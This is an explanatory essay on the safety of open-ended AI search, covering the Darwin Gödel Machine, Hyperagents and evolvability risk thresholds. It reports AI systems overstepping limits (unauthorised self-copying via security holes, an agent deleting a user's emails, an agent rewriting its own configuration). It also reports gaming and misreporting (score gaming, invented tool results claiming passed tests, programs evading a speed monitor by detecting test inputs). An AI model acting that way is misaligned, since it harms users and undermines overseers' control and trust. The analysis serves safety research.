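# Safety priorities if open-ended methods become a main route to AI capability

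## What open-ended methods are and how one search runs

Open-ended methods are computer searches that keep producing new and varied results with no single final goal. In AI research the results may be neural networks, software agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools) or training tasks. Most of these searches copy earlier results, change the copies and select among them, a procedure borrowed from biological evolution. The field grew out of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, and long dealt mainly with mazes, virtual creatures and simulated robots. More recently, researchers have used language models to make the changes, and the results now include coding agents that rewrite their own code.

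### Searching with and without a target

In a directed search, someone states the objective as a measure of success, the computer scores each candidate against it, and the best candidates go on to the next round. This works well when small gains in the score lead step by step to the goal. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes two ways it fails when the goal is very ambitious.

The score may give no signal. In an example Clune borrows from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, nobody could breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting the ones that do best on IQ tests, because the tests can't distinguish between organisms until some are as clever as a child. The score may also reward moves toward a dead end, in which case researchers call it deceptive. A patron who wanted a microwave oven and paid engineers for devices that heated food ever faster would probably have ended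 up with very good stoves, whereas the microwave oven came out of work on radar.

An open-ended search keeps a result because it differs from earlier ones or does well in its own niche, then uses it as a stepping stone toward results that nobody has specified. Lehman and Stanley's Novelty Search is an extreme version that ignores the goal and rewards only new behaviour. It solved problems on which goal-driven search got stuck. Clune doubts that novelty alone is enough and prefers "quality diversity" algorithms, which look for the best result of each type, such as the fastest tall, thin robot and the fastest short, heavy one. A design from one niche can then replace the best one in another, much as radar technology was later used in microwave ovens. Clune also grants that aiming directly at a skill may be the practical choice when a learner is already close to it.

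### A definition that depends on an observer

Of the many definitions of open-endedness, the one that matters most for safety work comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024). Under this definition, a system is open-ended to an observer if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. An artifact is anything the system produces, such as a design, a program or a trained agent.

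Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended agents, adopt this definition and restate it as two inequalities. In slightly simpler notation, let $D(s,u)$ be the average loss, which measures how badly an observer who has watched the system up to time $s$ predicts the artifact that appears at a later time $u$. Novelty is the condition

$$\text{for all } s<u \text{ there is some } v>u \text{ with}\quad D(s,v) > D(s,u).$$

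In words: freeze the observer's knowledge today. Whatever future artifact one picks, a still later one will surprise this frozen observer more. Learnability is the condition

$$\text{for all } s<u<v:\quad D(u,v) < D(s,v).$$

Here, an observer who has seen more of the output always predicts the same later artifact better than one who has seen less.

An open-ended system has to keep surprising its observer (novelty) in ways that make sense afterwards (learnability). A television that shows random noise fails on novelty, because once the viewer has learned the statistics of the noise, nothing on the screen is more surprising than what came before. If a remote control occasionally switches the set to an arbitrary new pattern of noise, each switch may surprise the viewer, but learnability fails because the old channels don't help predict the next one.

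Under this definition, a system can be open-ended for only a limited time. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended and give the example of AdA, an agent that learns games in a simulated 3D world, whose behaviour stopped yielding much novelty after about a month of training. A system can also meet the definition while pursuing a fixed objective. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended, although it was trained only to win at Go. Sheth and colleagues, by contrast, describe open-ended AI as working without an explicit goal. Knowing that a system uses a fixed score is therefore not enough to tell whether it is open-ended, and the coding search described below uses one.

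### AI-generating algorithms

An AI-generating algorithm applies this kind of search to AI itself. Clune introduced the term for an algorithm that starts from something simple and learns how to produce general AI, by which Clune means AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. In the "manual" approach, by contrast, researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and must later work out how to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. Clune's alternative has three pillars: searching for network architectures, searching for the learning algorithms that train them, and automatically generating environments to learn in. Generating environments is the least studied pillar and, Clune thinks, the hardest. POET, an early attempt by Clune and colleagues, copies and alters obstacle courses for simulated walking robots. It aims for courses that are neither hopeless nor trivial for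 the current robots, and moves robots between courses when one trained elsewhere does better. The main argument for AI-generating algorithms is that Darwinian evolution, a very simple procedure, produced the human mind. But evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and nobody knows which of its ingredients could be left out of a version that uses less. Clune judged this path more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though with high uncertainty, and it is still unclear whether open-ended methods will become a main route.

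### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine is much smaller than an AI-generating algorithm, and it is a good example to learn from because Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe every step in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs aren't feasible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine instead makes a change, tests the result and keeps whatever still works.

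The search begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small amount of Python code. The code gives the model its instructions and two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views files and overwrites them whole. This agent is the first entry in the archive, which stores earlier variants (agents the search has produced). The search picks new parents from this archive.

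Each round opens with a draw from the archive. A variant's chance of becoming a parent rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of test tasks that variant $i$ solves and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. Dividing by the sum of all the weights gives the probability. Take a variant that solves half the tasks and has nine children: its weight is 0.05. A variant that solves only a fifth of the tasks and has no children gets 0.047, so the two have almost the same chance. Every variant with less than a perfect score stays in the draw.

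The parent then modifies itself. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, chooses one general improvement and describes it in a software issue. The parent works on this issue as it would any other coding task, but edits its own code. This produces a new agent, the child, and the parent stays in the archive unchanged.

The child is then tested on coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran the search separately on two benchmarks: SWE-bench, where an agent must fix issues in existing Python projects, and Polyglot, which has programming tasks in six languages. To save money, they tested in stages. A child first attempted 10 tasks and went on to 50 more only if it did well enough. On SWE-bench, a child that solved over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two attempted 200 tasks in total.

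A child enters the archive, even with a low score, if it runs and can still edit a codebase, which it needs to do to modify itself again. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the children had this basic ability.

Fitness is whatever decides in practice which variants the search copies. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it combines the benchmark score, the number of children and the basic ability to edit code, so it is broader than the reported score. A lineage is the chain of parents and changes that led to a variant. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, two children, at rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, so a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both.

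### What the search achieved

After 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes were ones a human engineer might have thought of: an editing tool that could view and replace a few lines at a time, several attempts at each task with a model picking the best one, and a way for later attempts to take account of earlier ones.

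Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the search with one part removed or changed. In one, the starting agent made all the modifications, so gains in coding skill could not improve later modifications. Another had no archive, and each new agent built on the latest working one. A third kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50-task subset) |
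|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance far more than removing self-improvement did. Without the archive, the Polyglot search made no progress, because one bad modification left every later one with a worse starting point. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while a run of either main baseline cost roughly $10,000, so the extra spending may explain some of the difference in results. Three runs on the cheaper Polyglot benchmark gave a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the result there. The gain was smaller on the full Polyglot benchmark (16.5 points) than on the 50 tasks that guided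 the search (24 points), which is what we would expect if part of the improvement was specific to those tasks.

All these scores come from models of 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the modifications and took the SWE-bench tests, and OpenAI's o3-mini took the Polyglot tests. We can infer little from them about what the same search would reach with a model of late 2026. The surrounding code might carry over to newer models, but the evidence is mixed. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped in and no further search, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks and the starting agent solved 19.0%. After the same kind of swap, the Polyglot agent barely beat the starting agent, solving 33.3% of tasks against 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

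### What stayed fixed, and what later systems made editable

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), divides self-improvement into changes to the foundation model (the numerical weights that training produces) and changes to the scaffold around it (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). Scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the scaffold and keeps its language model frozen. Zhang and colleagues left rewriting training scripts to future work. The agent also could not change the benchmark or the rules for choosing parents and admitting children, although one variant gamed its score in a side experiment.

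The prompt that o1 used to turn test logs into the next instruction was also fixed. People had written it for coding, which suited a search over coding agents. A coding agent that gets better at its test tasks also gets better at modifying itself, because both are programming. This doesn't hold in other domains, such as poetry, where an agent that writes better poems doesn't get better at editing its own source code as a result.

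*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that fixed step. (Jenny Zhang is the first author of both papers.) A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent's starting instruction is little more than "Modify any part of the codebase". The archive and the draw for parents work much as before.

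| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Prompts, tools and code for the task | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that decides what to change next | Partly fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one trial |
| Test tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |

The new system did about as well on Polyglot as the old one, and it also worked outside coding. One task was to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper. Accuracy on unseen papers rose from zero to 71%, but the zero is misleading because the starting agent failed to give its answers in the required format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at a median of zero on this task. A version that people had adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, which was not statistically significantly different from 71%. A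 cautious reading is that the editable procedure at least matched human customisation.

A transfer experiment gives better evidence that the improvement procedure itself had improved. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from runs on paper review and robot training and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With the meta agent held constant for 50 iterations, these hyperagents produced graders that gained 0.63 in accuracy, while the starting hyperagent produced a median gain of zero. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.62, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.10, so the hyperagents mostly carried over skill at making better agents. The evolved code suggests where this skill came from. Without being told to, the hyperagents had built tools to track scores across generations and a memory file with notes on what had gone wrong. In one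 note, a hyperagent recorded that a recent change had made the paper reviewer far too lenient and described a correction.

Even so, gains levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and the researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. They kept the evaluator, the task data and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents out of the agents' reach, partly for safety and partly to keep runs comparable.

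In the only trial where the experimenters did not fix the rule for choosing parents, the search began by picking them at random, and the newest agent in the archive could rewrite the rule. In every run, the agents soon arrived at versions of a textbook method for balancing promising candidates against neglected ones. Their average test performance was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the rule that people had designed, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is a modest engineering result, but it means that the agents had taken over from the experimenters some control over which agents the search copied.

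Other groups have adopted the design. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a "hyper agent" that edits both itself and a second agent, which rewrites optimisation software. It takes its method of choosing parents from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The paper lists the evaluation protocol among the project's source files and treats all of those files as editable, whereas in *Hyperagents* the evaluator is not editable.

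In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control copying, as in the laboratory searches above. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and nobody controls copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, disagree with Boudry about how close AI has come to the ecosystem scenario.

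## Deciding which systems need separate safety work

An organisation that runs many automated searches can't do separate safety work on all of them, so its first safety task is to decide which ones need it. This is hard because researchers disagree about whether open-ended systems pose a separate safety problem at all.

### A difference in kind or in difficulty

Sheth and colleagues think they do. In their view, the risks of open-ended AI differ qualitatively from those of models that stay fixed or have a bounded task, and existing safety frameworks alone are unlikely to cover them. They lay out the contrast in a table of ten rows, and six of these bear most directly on the dispute:

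| | General AI safety | Open-ended AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Fixed or explicitly stated | Not fixed; goals emerge from the process |
| Time span | Finite, or divided into episodes | Long, possibly unlimited |
| Evaluation | Once or periodically | Continuously |
| What to align | One trained system, with a reward or with people's preferences | A process that keeps changing |
| Unfamiliar situations | Usually limited or tied to the task | Created by the system itself, without limit |
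| Tracing causes | Often reproducible | Hard to reproduce or attribute |

Some of these rows describe differences of degree. Continuous evaluation, for instance, is periodic evaluation with very short gaps. The row on objectives would be a difference in kind, but it doesn't fit every open-ended system, since the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed benchmark score. The row on what to align gives the strongest reason to treat open-ended systems as a separate problem. Engineers can test the same fixed model that people will use, but with an open-ended system they test one variant, and people may end up using a descendant that nobody has tested.

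Sheth and colleagues express this in a formula. Let $R_s(u)$ be the harm that an observer who has watched the system up to time $s$ expects from the artifact that appears at time $u$, and let $\epsilon$ be the highest acceptable level of harm. Safety certification fails over time if

$$\text{there are } s<u<v \text{ with}\quad R_s(u)\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_s(v)>\epsilon.$$

The formula describes a case where an earlier artifact is acceptably safe and a later one is not, so a pass for the earlier one doesn't show that the later one is safe. The definition of open-endedness doesn't guarantee that this will happen, because an artifact can be novel and still harmless. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that a parallel formula for alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. The formula also fits a company that releases a new model every few months, since a safe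 model can have an unsafe successor.

Rohin Shah took the opposing view in 2020, in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, which summarised *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020). Shah thought the safety work for open-ended search would look very similar to the work for general AI built through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error. Shah saw "differences in difficulty", but thought researchers would need to solve the same problems.

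This is Shah's opinion. Ecoffet and colleagues argue for a separate safety agenda, mainly because the designer of an open-ended search has only indirect influence on what it produces. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but someone who wants general intelligence from an open-ended search might reward survival and reproduction in a simulated world and hope that intelligence emerges. If the resulting agents can learn, they may also come to pursue something other than what was rewarded, much as humans evolved sexual desire because it led to children and then invented birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues say that these levels of optimisation make open-ended search qualitatively different from directed search. Yet they conclude from the indirectness only that safety problems "may be more challenging", and Shah could agree with that.

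Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Sheth and colleagues compare open-ended systems with static or task-bounded models. Shah compares them with very capable agents that have learned from rewards, which can also acquire goals that nobody wrote down. An open-ended system can pose a different kind of safety problem from a fixed model, but only a harder version of the problem posed by a powerful reinforcement learner. Sheth and colleagues also describe a continuum from static to fully open-ended systems, and say that several of the risks appear in weaker form in systems such as language models with long-term memory. Neither side has an experiment that would settle the matter.

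Whether open-ended search poses a new kind of safety problem or only a harder version of existing ones affects what researchers should work on. If the problem is new, safety teams need methods that nobody has yet fully worked out: benchmarks that change along with the system, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) aimed at the whole search, and ways to cut off a dangerous line of development early. Passing a standard test of a single model would then be weak evidence that the search that produced it is safe. If the problem is only harder, researchers can continue their existing work on topics such as interpretability (understanding how a network works inside) and human oversight, but open-ended search will need more of it. Most of the projects that Ecoffet and colleagues propose fit the second case. Shah expected most readers to find them familiar, except for experiments on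 how far anyone can predict and steer such a search.

On either view, someone classifying a system first needs to know whether it will keep changing after testing, and what drives the changes.

### Five properties to check

A practical test comes from Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a short response in the journal PNAS to an article by Müller and colleagues. Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful, but think it will be hard to govern by until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks beyond the model to the whole system around it, including its memory, its tools and its means of making copies. The assessor checks whether this system contains a working evolutionary loop, and looks at five properties:

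- Making new instances: the system can copy itself or start new agents on its own. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt to do so, and another in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting security holes in the host machines.
- Heritable persistence: something that shapes behaviour carries over, such as a prompt, a memory, a tool, a piece of code or an adapter (a small add-on to a model's weights). A child in the Darwin Gödel Machine starts with its parent's code plus the latest change.
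- Variation: what carries over can change, through rewriting, further training, merging models or creating tools. Rana and Singh's example is Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run.
- Selection pressure: some variants last longer or spread further than others. The cause may be a benchmark, but it may also be sales, user engagement or evasion. If a monitor shuts down every misbehaving agent it detects, the ones that remain include those it can't detect.
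- Access to an environment: the system can act on the world through a browser, a command line, a cloud account, a robot or an organisation's internal procedures. An assistant that can delete its user's emails has this kind of access.

Darwinian evolution requires instances, heredity, variation and selection, so checking for all four shows whether the system can evolve. Access to an environment mainly affects how much harm the results could do, although an open environment can also be a source of selection.

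Rana and Singh say that many current governance frameworks focus on factors such as intended use, capability and human oversight. Checking these is still necessary, but it doesn't show when a system that people update occasionally has become a population of agents that persist, change and compete. This gap also weakens tests for deception, because a deceptive agent matters more if its descendants can inherit the trait and spread.

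### Thresholds for recursive self-improvement

Another distinction is between routine AI development and recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as a loop in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. A program that tunes a model once and stops is therefore routine development, because the improved model makes no further improvements.

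Classifying a system as recursively self-improving doesn't establish how dangerous it is. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson treats which configurations need stronger safeguards as a separate question. When the institute announced the project in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), it said there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. It also expects self-improvement to arrive through many compounding steps instead of one breakthrough, so there may be no obvious moment to act.

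Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets a much higher bar, which is an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company wrote, "We are not there yet." In September 2026, Scribner reported in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI saw the training of new models coming close to the threshold. One OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of experimental models, although people still directed the experiments. Scribner notes that crossing the threshold is not dangerous by itself, and that the fear is of rogue agents combined with a lack of human control.

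The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how much these two standards differ. Its agents get better at improving themselves, so it fits most of the institute's definition, but its frozen language model leaves it far from Anthropic's threshold. Part of the confusion arises because people use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three processes, as the LessWrong forum post *recursive self improvement is three different things* explains. One of them is merely better scaffolding around an unchanged model. The processes differ in speed, in how easily outsiders can observe them and in what they mean for governance.

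A graded scale is one way around this. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts to build itself"), a commentary that first appeared in the Chinese newspaper *Economic Observer*, proposes five levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with ordinary research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically toward a fixed target | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes structures | Limited resources and compulsory outside tests |
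| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Improves itself fully | No unsupervised development, in principle; international evaluation of all experiments |

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed target, as at level 2, but it also changes its own structure, as at level 3. Level 3 seems the better fit because its agents rewrite the code that makes the next change.

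Self-improvement and evolvability can also occur separately, so checking for only one would leave a gap. Agents that copy themselves from machine to machine could evolve to be harder to remove without becoming any better at AI research, and a threshold for self-improvement would miss them. A single system could redesign itself repeatedly without any population of variants to select from.

### Sorting four systems

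The simplest of the four cases below is a one-off hyperparameter search. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as how large a step the training program takes at each update. The search tries many combinations, keeps the best one and ends. The case at the other extreme is a population of agents that copy themselves without anyone controlling the copying.

| Property | One-off hyperparameter search | Darwin Gödel Machine | Personal agent that edits its own memory | Freely copied agents |
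|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instances | Only training runs that a fixed script starts | Yes; the search program starts each child | No, unless someone copies the agent | Yes |
| Heritable persistence | None, or a few numbers | Yes: code and prompts | Yes: memories and standing instructions | Yes: whatever the copies carry |
| Variation | Only within ranges that people set | Yes; agents edit their own code | Yes | Yes, if the copies can change |
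| Selection pressure | Score on test data | Mainly benchmark score and ability to edit code | Weak: what the user keeps or corrects | Survival, popularity, evasion |
| Access to an environment | None beyond the training computers | Command line and files | Often wide: email, browser, files | Wide: any machine they can reach |
| Result | Ordinary safety work | Separate work, as a breeder scenario | Repeat safety tests after changes; separate work if the changes spread | Separate work, urgently, as an ecosystem scenario |

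Personal agents are the hardest to classify. Sheth and colleagues describe two incidents with OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, though their accounts come from online posts, not controlled studies. In one, the agent scheduled a nightly task that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the resulting drift only two weeks later. The agent had heredity and variation, and its behaviour changed without any copying.

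In the other incident, an OpenClaw agent working on a user's email inbox had been told to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the contents and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. This failure involved neither self-modification nor selection, so a system with a low evolvability score could fail the same way. An organisation can use the assessment to decide whether to add safety work for evolution, but not as a substitute for ordinary safety work.

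The result also depends on where the assessor draws the boundary of the system. OpenClaw's users share add-on skills through a public registry, which reportedly grew to more than 5,400 skills within 60 days of the product's launch. Some skills in the wider OpenClaw ecosystem let an agent modify its configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user. Each user who installs a skill copies it into their own agent, and people can alter the skill and share the new version. An assessor who looks at the registry would therefore find something close to an evolving population, but one who looks at a single agent would not, because the agent makes no copies of itself.

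### Where the test is vague

Rana and Singh give no scoring rule or cut-off, and counting properties produces odd results. Some hyperparameter searches are evolutionary, copying the best settings and changing them slightly. On a generous reading, such a search has four of the five properties even though it can pass on only a few numbers, while the personal agent with access to someone's email has only three.

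Rana and Singh also leave unclear what makes replication "autonomous". In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program creates each child without human approval, but people wrote that program and decided how long it would run. The system qualifies if "autonomous" means that no person approves each copy, but not if it means that the agent itself decides to make copies. "Selection pressure", by contrast, is too broad. Rana and Singh count market performance as a form of it, so it applies to every AI product on sale.

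The four Darwinian properties are more useful as a single question: can changes to behaviour build up from one copy or session to the next without a person approving them? If they can, the urgency of the extra work should depend on the type of change and the system's access to the outside world. Under this rule, the evolutionary hyperparameter search stays in the ordinary category, and the personal agent needs new safety tests whenever its standing instructions change. The answer can also change over time. A personal agent that gains a cloud account, and can then run copies of itself, needs a new assessment even if its model is the same.

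### What a wrong classification costs

If an organisation treats an evolving system as routine, it will test the system once and go on trusting the result after the system has changed. How serious this mistake is depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. The people who run a laboratory search can stop it and delete its archive, but when agents are freely copied, there may be nobody who can find all the copies and switch them off.

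Requiring separate safety work for too many systems wastes effort and can hinder safety work itself. Hyperparameter searches are routine in machine learning, so a team that sent each one to a special review would have less time for the systems that need it. Some open-ended searches are also safety tools. Sheth and colleagues mention searches that generate varied attacks to find weaknesses in other models, and heavy restrictions would slow these searches down.

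Müller and colleagues put far more weight on the first mistake. They argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry considered their assessment of how near the danger is "overstated". The precautionary principle they invoke, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, is more modest than their rule. It rules out using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone *cost-effective* measures against serious or irreversible damage. By that standard, a doubtful classification justifies cheap steps, such as logging a system's changes and repeating its safety tests. A licence requirement or a ban costs much more, and needs better evidence that the system can evolve and that people could not stop it.

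## Choosing what the search rewards

Once an organisation knows that a search needs separate safety work, it has to decide what the search will reward. The reward largely determines which variants the search copies, and so what later variants are like. Designers of an open-ended search seldom know how to reward the result they want, so they reward something easier to measure and hope it leads to that result.

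### Three levels of incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels. The ideal objective is what the designers want, including things they may never write down, such as not harming anyone. The explicit incentives are the selection rule they write into the search. The agent incentives are what a variant comes to pursue, if it can learn.

Explicit incentives can differ from the ideal objective. Suppose designers want clean floors and reward a robot vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it collects. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the robot might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt for ever. The designers can fix this by rewarding clean floors instead.

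Now suppose the designers have done so, but every floor in training was pale and all the dirt was dark. The robot may have learned to pursue dark spots, which worked perfectly in training, but in a house with a patterned carpet it would scrub the pattern. This time the agent incentives don't match the explicit incentives. Rewriting the reward wouldn't help, because the robot already earned the maximum reward in training. The designers would need more varied training, or some way to see what the robot is pursuing.

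In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is often only what Ecoffet and colleagues call a "speculative hypothesis" about which creative forces will produce good results. For example, a designer who rewards survival in the hope of getting intelligence assumes that survival requires intelligence, but bacteria survive very well without it. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products.

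Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, with its fixed benchmark, depends on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues built a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, because benchmark scores and the potential for self-improvement don't match. Their system judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform. This is a better-informed guess, but the designers are still rewarding a proxy for what they want.

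### When departing from the incentives is good

Ecoffet and colleagues apply the three levels to biological evolution, treating it as if someone had set it up to produce beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with that objective, yet humans still evolved. Hunger and sexual desire evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but in rich countries today, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

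Many safety researchers would read this as a warning, but Ecoffet and colleagues also see reason for hope. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth, including love, justice and creativity, exists because humans don't pursue reproduction at all costs. A society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would eliminate these things as wasteful. It may therefore be desirable for agents in an open-ended search to depart from the search's incentives.

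The example shows only that departing from an incentive can be good when the incentive is a poor stand-in for the ideal objective, as reproduction was for humans. An agent that departs from a sensible rule in its explicit incentives, such as asking before deleting a user's files, is unsafe. The freedom that let humans pursue justice also led to drug addiction, which hardly anyone would choose on reflection.

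Humans approve of the values evolution gave them, but an imaginary designer of evolution might not. The people who run an AI search are in that designer's position, and their agents might endorse values that these people find appalling. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any ability could pursue almost any goal, and they consider the philosophical support for it relatively strong. Capable agents might reason their way to human moral judgements if there are objective moral facts, as moral realism holds, but philosophers disagree about whether there are.

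Continued selection makes good departures from the written reward even rarer. An agent that declines to exploit a flawed test will lose to one that exploits it, so departures that lower the score tend to disappear from the population. But perfect obedience to a bad reward isn't safe either, so designers should compare what their agents pursue with the ideal objective as well as with the written reward.

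### Selection for traits nobody scored

Designers don't fully control fitness, even when they write the reward well. Some fitness is emergent, meaning it arises from the system or its surroundings without anyone choosing it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from early experiments in which researchers evolved computer programs by randomly changing and recombining them. The programs kept getting longer, and most of the added code did nothing.

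Researchers who evolved computer programs found that the programs grew longer even though nobody had rewarded length. A random change to working code usually does damage, and extra lines that don't matter make damage less likely. If a program has 20 lines and 10 of them matter, a random change hits a line that matters half the time. If the program has 100 lines and the same 10 matter, the chance is one in ten. The longer program is no better at its task, but more of its children work as well as it does, so its descendants spread. This slowed improvement, because long programs took longer to test and fewer changes had any effect. When other researchers let the rate of random change itself evolve, it fell to zero, which protected the current generation but ended adaptation.

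A system can also rely on emergent fitness alone. In 1990 the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, which had no scoring rule. Its self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but parasites emerged the first time it ran without crashing. A parasite had no copying code of its own and ran a neighbour's instead, so it was shorter and took less processor time to copy. Programs immune to the parasites evolved next, along with others that captured the parasites' processor time.

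The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule may favour code that keeps working after careless changes, although the benchmark doesn't measure this. Suppose two variants, A and B, have equal scores and ten children each. Eight of A's children can still edit code, but only four of B's can, so A's family has more entries in the archive. If all the children score the same as their parents and have no children of their own yet, A's family is almost twice as likely as B's to supply the next parent. This effect is an inference from the rule, and nobody has shown that it happened.

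The pressure behind that seemingly harmless, even useful, trait could also favour code whose behaviour changes little when it is modified, as happened in the overgrown programs. Those modifications might include people's attempts to correct a fault. Traits that tend to accompany capability can also spread without being scored. Designers can't learn any of this by reading the reward, so they also have to look at which variants leave the most descendants and why.

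### Raising the score without solving the problem

Variants can also score well on what the designers measured without doing what the designers wanted. Researchers in digital evolution have known this for decades. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and rewarded their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

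GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, rewarded each repaired program for the number of tests it passed. When researchers used it on a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the reward depended on how closely a program's output matched files containing the right answers. One variant deleted those files, and the scoring code then gave every variant a perfect score.

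In a third case, programs evaded a test without access to the scoring code. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while, then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. Making the inputs random helped only partly, because some programs then did the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time and passed the test by chance. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

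Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes, largely from 90 submissions, because they were surprising. The collection shows that score gaming can take many forms, but not how often it happens. Random changes and selection were enough to produce the gaming, and none of these programs understood that it was being tested.

### The gamed score in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a fault in its own agents by searching for ones that prevented it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked with a very long input, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text. For instance, it might report that all the tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

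Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It earned one point on a task if the check found no invented tool use, and a second if the model also used tools every time it ran. The final score was the average. To detect invented tool use, the experimenters had the agent's code add markers to its records whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves, and they were told to leave the markers alone.

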